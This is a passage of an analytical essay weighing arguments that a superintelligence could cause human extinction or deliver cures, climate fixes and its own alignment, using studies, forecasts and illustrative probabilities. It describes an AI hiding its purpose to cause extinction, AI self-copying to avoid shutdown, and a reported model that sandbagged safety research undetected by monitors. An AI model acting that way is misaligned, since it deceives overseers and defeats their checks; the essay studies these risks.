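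The opposite claim is also hard to test. Andreessen writes that AI will not destroy the world, but each year in which it doesn't do so does little to confirm his claim, because many people who worry about AI would also expect the world to survive until a superintelligence exists.

### Searches for a pathway

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They defined extinction as the death of every human, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

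The team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that an AI probably couldn't kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, because people live in too many places. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either. But they thought that engineered disease was a plausible threat, and that greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the planet uninhabitable.

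Killing everyone is far harder than killing almost everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The hardest part would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. He also says an AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, get help from humans while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. He considers it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps by accident.

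The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. That is compatible with Vermeer's conclusion but addresses a different question, because the scenarios involve an AI with abilities that present systems may not have.

This search is the most useful so far for assessing the premise about ability, because it started from a hypothesis that the researchers could have kept. But only three people took part, and they examined three well-known threats, so the study provides little evidence about methods nobody has thought of. It also gives no probability for either of the threats that the team found plausible.

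The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone quickly. Once in control, it could take as long as it needed, and people could do little to stop it. This makes extinction easier to explain, but anyone who accepts the reply still needs a reason to think that an AI could take control.

In October 2026 Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki approached the problem more like safety engineers in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They don't offer a full scenario or a probability. They break a catastrophe into stages and ask which barrier would have to fail at each one:

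1. An AI system, or people using one, starts a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
6. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left also fail.

The list makes it easier to see what a piece of evidence supports. An AI that solves a famous mathematical problem shows great ability, but that hardly bears on whether people could contain a spreading disaster or recover from it. Evidence about a cyberattack might support the first two stages but not the last three. If humanity instead lost control gradually, by handing over more and more decisions, an AI wouldn't need to win a battle.

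None of these searches has produced a complete pathway with every link checked. This should lower the probability that a pathway exists, according to the formula for failed searches, but only slightly, because few people have looked systematically and a successful search might have been kept secret.

### Why experts and forecasters disagree

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may not be estimating the same thing, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

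In the summer of 2022, researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause, not just AI, at 20%, according to Longterm Wiki. The two groups disagreed widely about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with a study reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the risk and 11 who were concerned about it. For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The study counted as an existential catastrophe either extinction or a collapse so severe that, for example, fewer than a million people would be alive for at least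 a million years. The table shows median estimates.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
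| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming, and their estimates of severe harm over 1,000 years were fairly close. They disagreed most about what would happen this century. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because they had different views on whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. They also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond.

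The two groups disagreed partly because they started from different past cases. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems would persuade them more.

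The groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Even learning the answer to that question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Such a question can still matter to the person answering it. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates this with a sceptic whose estimate starts at 1% and who gives a certain event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the estimate rises to about 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 0.4%. Changes of that size are large for the sceptic but would be small for someone who starts at 25%.

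### Whether naming pathways changed anyone's mind

The sceptics' median estimate changed by only 0.02 percentage points over eight weeks of argument. The concerned group's median fell by five points, but many participants didn't attribute their changes to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

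The study doesn't isolate the effect of naming pathways, because the participants discussed everything at once. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the small change. The result seems to conflict with the experiments in which people gave higher probabilities after reading a list of causes. But those people were seeing the lists for the first time, while many of these forecasters had probably met the main scenarios before.

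Vermeer's team may be the better example of people whose views changed. They expected to find no convincing scenario, but afterwards Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that it isn't absurd to say AI could kill everyone. They had worked through the obstacles themselves, which may be more persuasive than reading somebody else's list. However, they published no estimates from before and after, so nobody can tell how much their views changed.

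Later work has mostly explained the disagreement without reducing it. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the 2023 collaboration, not a new round. Most of the forecasters' short-term questions won't have answers until 2030. The estimates also predate the advances of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same forecasters would say today.

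*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. It uses language models to break their arguments into premises, and finds 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides disagreed mostly about what causes what and what will happen, and less about values or present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they differ on how quickly AI will become capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

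Across all the topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. If sceptics generally distrust long arguments, as the forecasters did, that would put pessimists at a small disadvantage whether or not they are right. The speakers never stated about a third of the causal premises. Stating them would let critics test them, even if it persuaded nobody.

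### When a small probability justifies action

People insure their houses against fire without expecting one, and it can likewise make sense to guard against an AI catastrophe that probably won't happen. One of the sceptical forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that even a 1% risk was high. Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying just as they would to a 25% chance.

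That is reasonable for cheap measures. About 8 billion people are alive, so a policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives on average. If it cost $10 billion, that would be $12,500 per life. If the true reduction were 100 times smaller, the cost would be $1.25 million per life, which is still not obviously absurd.

The difference between a 1% risk and a 25% risk matters a great deal when a measure would itself do serious harm. Suppose that halting AI for ten years would prevent it from saving a million lives a year. Ten million people would die as a result, so to save more of the eight billion people now alive than it loses, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.12% should oppose the halt even if it would remove all of the risk. Someone who puts it at 20% should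 support the halt even if it would remove only a hundredth of the risk. The case for a halt is stronger if future generations are counted, and weaker if AI could do more for people now alive than this example assumes. The figure of a million lives a year is also a prediction without a pathway, so the numbers on both sides of the calculation may be poorly grounded.

Vermeer opposes shutting AI down for a similar reason. He writes in Scientific American that people care a great deal about the likely benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

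In his a16z essay, Andreessen objects that some people treat their inability to rule out a catastrophe as a reason for extreme measures, including military strikes on data centres. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a trillion people if you refuse. You may be almost certain he is lying, but however low a probability you give his threat, he can name a number of victims large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

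One answer is that an unsupported threat has an equally unsupported opposite. Perhaps the stranger's magic works only if you *do* pay. If nothing makes one story more likely than the other, they cancel out, and you have no reason to pay. Likewise, someone could imagine that AI will destroy humanity, or that humanity will die out because it lacked an AI that could have saved it. To justify action, a person needs evidence that the action is more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one. Such evidence exists for AI but not for the stranger, since companies are trying to build these systems and researchers can study earlier versions. People disagree about how strong that evidence is.

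This objection applies to people who think the argument is probably wrong but support drastic measures just in case. It doesn't apply to MIRI's reasoning, because MIRI puts the probability of extinction above 90% and so isn't relying on a tiny probability.

The lack of a pathway also makes it harder to choose what to do. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety. Most of these would be useful even if AI were harmless, but the first three protect only against methods people have thought of. To guard against unknown methods, people have to control the AI itself. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt advanced AI projects everywhere, and notes that it could also help with smaller accidents. An off switch works against methods nobody has foreseen, but people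 would have to use it before a superintelligence could stop them.

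## The argument that a superintelligence would find cures, clean energy and its own safeguards

The belief that a superintelligence could do almost anything it tried also supports the best-known hopes for AI. AI company leaders predict an end to disease and climate change, and some researchers expect AI to work out how to make its successors safe. These predictions differ greatly in how much of a pathway they specify.

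### Disease

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins. In 2025 he said on American television that AI could end all disease, possibly within ten years (Business Today, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years*, 2025). His forecast included a timeframe but not the steps for getting there. In 2026, as he prepared to spend more time at the drug company Isomorphic, he wrote more modestly that AI should "help finally cure diseases like cancer" (*Cure all disease*, 2026).

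The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a congressional hearing that AI might make the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American drugs, "irrelevant". According to a column on techyes.pages.dev, his reasoning is that AI could help develop and approve new drugs. That reasoning removes a step from the usual pathway, with no account of how anyone would learn whether a drug was safe.

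The most detailed case is *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would hold it back. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory may likewise gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else. He names five such limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as regulation, and the laws of physics. He thinks intelligence can get around some of these over time, for instance by inventing a test in a dish to replace one in live animals.

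Amodei's proposed pathway is the faster development of research tools. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering cells, and that these discoveries together drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill, and that many of the discoveries could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. These are good reasons to think that ideas were scarce. But a history of discoveries leaves out the equally clever people who searched for 25 years and found nothing. Successful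 scientists also attract money and good students, which may be partly why the same people make several discoveries.

The estimate depends heavily on his further assumption that the rest of biology mostly follows from these discoveries. If all progress sped up tenfold, ten years would bring 100 years of progress. If only half of it did and the rest continued at its present pace, ten years would bring 55.

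Amodei has described a pathway to faster research, which is more than most optimists offer, but not to any particular cure. He suggests some possible advances, such as better control over stem cells, and leaves the AI to find the treatments.

He openly relies on a trend for his boldest prediction, a doubling of the human lifespan. Life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, and he writes that "human science would probably find a way to continue this trend". But much of that rise came from fewer children dying. If half of all babies in a country died at birth and everyone else lived to 80, life expectancy would be 40. Saving all the babies would double it to 80 without anyone living past 80. A second doubling would require older people to live much longer, and the trend is little evidence of whether that is possible.

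### A drug that AI found

Rentosertib is an example of a drug that AI helped design quickly but could not speed through the later stages of development. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within about two to four years of diagnosis. At the end of 2019, the company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug would block, and it then used AI to design the drug. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that AI gets the company from nothing to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

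The first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, received a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The table follows the company's plan.

| Stage | Planned time | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | 26 months, to November 2028 | Suitable patients at about 50 sites |
| Treating the last patient for a year | 12 months, to November 2029 | The course of the disease |
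| Producing first results | 1 month, to December 2029 | Data analysis |
| Applying for approval | 3 months, to March 2030 | The company's paperwork |
| Getting a decision | 6 months, to September 2030 | Regulators |

The project would take almost 11 years from the choice of the protein. An AI that designed the drug instantly would have saved at most 18 months, or about 14% of that time.

More intelligence could still shorten some of the later stages. The plan works out to about one patient per site every four months. An AI that searched medical records might find patients faster. Having four times as many sites could in principle cut recruitment from 26 months to six or seven, though that depends more on money and staff than on ideas. Analysis and paperwork could shrink to days. The year of treatment is harder to shorten, because doctors are watching how quickly patients' lungs get worse.

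Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many patients, or about 36 instead of 320. He points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months.

That reply is strong where the benefit is large and appears quickly. It is weaker for safety, because a small trial can easily miss a rare side effect. One that harms one patient in 300 has about a 66% chance of appearing among 320 people who take a drug, but only an 11% chance among 36. The vaccine trials finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading fast, so enough volunteers caught it within months to show a difference. Ageing causes its damage over decades, and Amodei concedes that even if someone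 doubled the human lifespan, it might be hard to know within five to ten years.

In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei puts the typical time for a drug to get through American or European regulation at seven to eight years, and warns that AI will "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. He suggests that AI could predict toxic effects, choose doses and stand in for some of the patients who would otherwise take a placebo. In a trial of 320 patients where half would take a placebo, replacing that half with a comparison based on past patients' data could halve the recruiting time.

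He also wants regulators to accept more surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. For ageing, a reliable surrogate may be the most important thing missing. If a blood test could reliably show within a year that someone was ageing more slowly, a trial could take a year. But surrogates can mislead. In an American trial in the late 1980s, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths. Researchers found this out only because they also counted deaths.

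The trial may also fail. *AI Meets IPF*, an article about rentosertib's development, notes that several late-stage trials for the same disease failed in the past decade. Success would provide a treatment for only one disease, though Zhavoronkov thinks the protein could matter in more than 60 conditions and perhaps in ageing itself. He says that proving this will take several more experiments.

### Climate

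The climate claims include much less of a pathway. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace (Fortune, 2024). He named two ingredients, nearly limitless intelligence and abundant energy, but nobody yet had the abundant energy. Earlier that year he had said that AI itself would need an energy breakthrough, according to Popular Science's *Sam Altman*, which adds that he had invested $375 million in a fusion company.

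Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expects AI's demand for power to far exceed any savings from conservation. According to TechSpot, he would still "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, objects that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI. This stake is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

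Schmidt's own explanation of why the world will miss its climate goals anyway further weakens his bet. He thinks "we're not organized to do it". If the world lacks organisation, a superb new battery solves the problem only if people build it and use it. A defender could reply that good technology reduces the need for organisation, since people buy cheap solar panels without a treaty requiring it. That has been true of solar panels, but someone still has to connect them to a grid, and someone has to pay for technology that benefits only the climate, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air.

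*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net-zero emissions by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. AI could speed up work on those. The rest depends on using technologies that already work. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023, a gap that is not due to a missing discovery in physics.

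They also estimate how much AI could cut emissions in three sectors by 2035:

- **Power.** AI could save 1.8 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, by forecasting supply and demand and running the grid better. It would do little to speed up the adoption of solar and wind, which are already cheap and attractive.
- **Meat and dairy.** AI could save 0.9 to 3.0 billion tonnes by making substitutes tastier and cheaper. The upper figure assumes that they take 27–50% of the market, compared with 8–14% without AI.
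- **Cars.** AI could save 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes, mostly by getting people to share vehicles.

The total is 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year, or 12–20% of what these sectors emitted in 2023. It exceeds the 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes that Stern and colleagues expect data centres to add. But more than half of the upper total depends on what people choose to eat. The estimate also leaves out rebound effects, in which people respond to a saving by consuming more, and uses of AI that raise emissions, such as finding more oil.

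The International Energy Agency (IEA) has published smaller figures, though they measure different things. In 2025, it estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5%, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). In 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of global final energy consumption by 2035, if energy companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. Companies in an IEA survey named a lack of digital skills as their biggest barrier.

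These estimates concern AI roughly as it is now, so they can't rule out that a superintelligence would do far better, but they do give a pathway for a modest contribution. Nobody has published a comparable account of how AI would fix the climate altogether, and many of the smaller claims are poorly supported too. Researchers working for campaign groups examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits and found that 36% cited no evidence, according to CAAD's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*. The 74% described as "unproven" in its headline includes every claim that didn't cite a published academic paper, so some may have had other support.

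### AI that makes its successors safe

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for a superintelligence, and one hope is that AI will work it out. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems. The team broke up the following year, but people still hope the idea will work.

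In the proposed pathway, developers first build a system that is good at research but not capable enough to be a serious threat. People check its work, then use the methods it has found to align a somewhat more capable system, which does the next round of research. They repeat this process until they reach superintelligence. The pathway still lacks the methods themselves and a way to check them once the work becomes too difficult for people to follow.

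Critics object that the plan is circular. If people can't tell whether an AI has the right goals, they can't trust its advice on how to give another AI the right goals. An AI with bad goals might recommend a method that passes those goals on.

Supporters reply that the early systems don't have to be trustworthy as long as people can check what they produce. Toolmakers once faced a similar problem when they needed a flat plate to test whether other plates were flat, but didn't have one. They solved it by grinding three plates against one another in turn until every pair fit. Two plates can fit together when one bulges and the other is hollow, but three plates can all fit one another only if all three are flat.

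This reply answers the charge of circularity, but it works only if the errors can be detected. Suppose each generation of AI has a 95% chance of passing the right goals to the next. After ten generations, the goals have about a 60% chance of still being right. If checks catch four out of five failures and developers can redo the failed generation, the chance rises to about 90%. If the AI systems doing the checking share the flaw or hide it, they catch nothing and the chance stays at about 60%.

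The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI has done best on problems where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. Some safety research can be checked this way too. For example, researchers can plant faults in a program and count how many a monitoring system finds. But a computer can't check in the same way whether a method will still work on a much more capable system, and Epoch AI found that models preferred their own research to better work by people. In November OpenAI reported that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research than on similar research into capabilities, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. The second step would fail if an automated researcher held back on the safety research the plan depends on and people had no other way to notice.

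### Putting numbers on one claim

Separating the chance that a workable route exists from the chance that the solver finds it makes it easier to see what these hopes depend on. Take the claim that within 15 years of the arrival of a superintelligence that wants to help, 60-year-olds will be able to get an approved treatment that adds 20 healthy years to their lives. The following figures are assumptions chosen for illustration:

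- **Biology:** there is a 60% chance that such a treatment is possible with tools that people or AI could build in that time.
- **Testing:** if it is possible, there is a 30% chance that trials could show that it works, and regulators approve it, before the deadline.
- **Search:** if both of those hold, there is a 90% chance that the superintelligence finds the treatment soon enough.

The chance that a workable route exists is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, and the chance that the claim comes true is 0.18 × 0.9, or about 16%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

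| Change | Chance that the claim comes true |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The superintelligence never misses a route (search 100%) | 18% |
| A similar treatment works in monkeys (biology 90%) | 24% |
| Researchers validate an early measure of ageing (testing 60%) | 32% |
| There is no deadline (testing 100%) | 54% |

Amodei would presumably choose a higher figure for testing, and the person who posted the rant about longevity would choose a lower one. They disagree mostly about how fast people could learn whether a treatment works. An optimist would therefore be more likely to persuade a sceptic by discussing blood tests than by discussing the AI's intelligence.

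### Whether both sides ask for the same evidence

Some people demand a pathway only for the outcomes they doubt. The investor Marc Andreessen asks what would falsify the prediction of catastrophe, yet in the same essay he suggests that AI will help to create new medicines, solve climate change and reach the stars. He doesn't say how, or what would show that he was wrong. The blogger Zvi, a partisan in this dispute, complains more broadly in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the opponents of people who warn about AI are more sensationalist than the people they criticise, citing a statement by Andreessen as an example.

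Pessimists can do the same thing in reverse. MIRI treats the lack of any known method for controlling an AI's goals as a strong reason to expect failure, but it doesn't treat the lack of any known method for defeating humanity as much of an obstacle. One defence is that people have to solve the first problem, whereas a superintelligence would have to solve the second. This defence is weaker against the plan to have AI do the alignment research, since a capable AI would then be working on both problems. MIRI would have to argue that such an AI might not want to help.

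*Playing in the dark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another example. It favors making AI go well but holds out little hope that even a superintelligence could resolve deep political disputes, such as the one between the Vatican and the Chinese Communist Party over who appoints China's Catholic bishops. Its author "cannot conceive" of a mechanism that would settle the dispute. This is an argument from a missing pathway, and it seems to follow only a short search for one. The two sides signed a provisional agreement on appointing bishops in 2018 and have renewed it several times. The agreement hasn't settled who has ultimate authority, so the post may be right about that, but human diplomats have still got further than the example suggests.

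Other writers are more even-handed. Bostrom and homosabiens believe that a superintelligence could probably both cure ageing and kill everyone. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's companion to his hopeful essay, considers the dangers of AI with exactly the same abilities. These cases are all hand-picked, so they don't show which side is more often inconsistent.

### Helpers and opponents

Expecting a superintelligence to find cures while doubting that it would defeat humanity isn't always a double standard, because people would help it with the first and resist the second. An AI looking for a cure could work openly. Governments and companies would give it laboratories, patients would volunteer, and after a failed trial people would want it to try again. An AI trying to defeat humanity would have to hide its plans, and people who noticed a failed attempt would try to shut it down.

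The same difference can also support the opposite conclusion. Cooperation means waiting for other people, and any of them can refuse. A new drug needs funders, volunteers, regulators and doctors to agree, while an attacker needs nobody's permission. A cure also has to fix one problem and leave the rest of the body working, and far fewer interventions do that than cause damage. Human opponents make mistakes, as the grandmasters did against Leela, but diseases don't. Diseases don't plan either, and most don't adapt to attempts to treat them, although infections and cancers can evolve resistance.

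These considerations don't clearly favour either prediction, but they make some combinations of beliefs hard to defend. Someone who expects cures to take decades because experiments on living things are slow should expect the same delay for any weapon that depends on new biology. Its maker could skip safety trials and regulators, but would still have to find out whether the weapon worked. Similarly, someone who thinks a superintelligence could defeat humanity with unfamiliar machines that it designed to work the first time has little reason to think cures would need years of laboratory work. They could still expect cures to arrive late, but only because of safety trials, regulators or the AI's goals.
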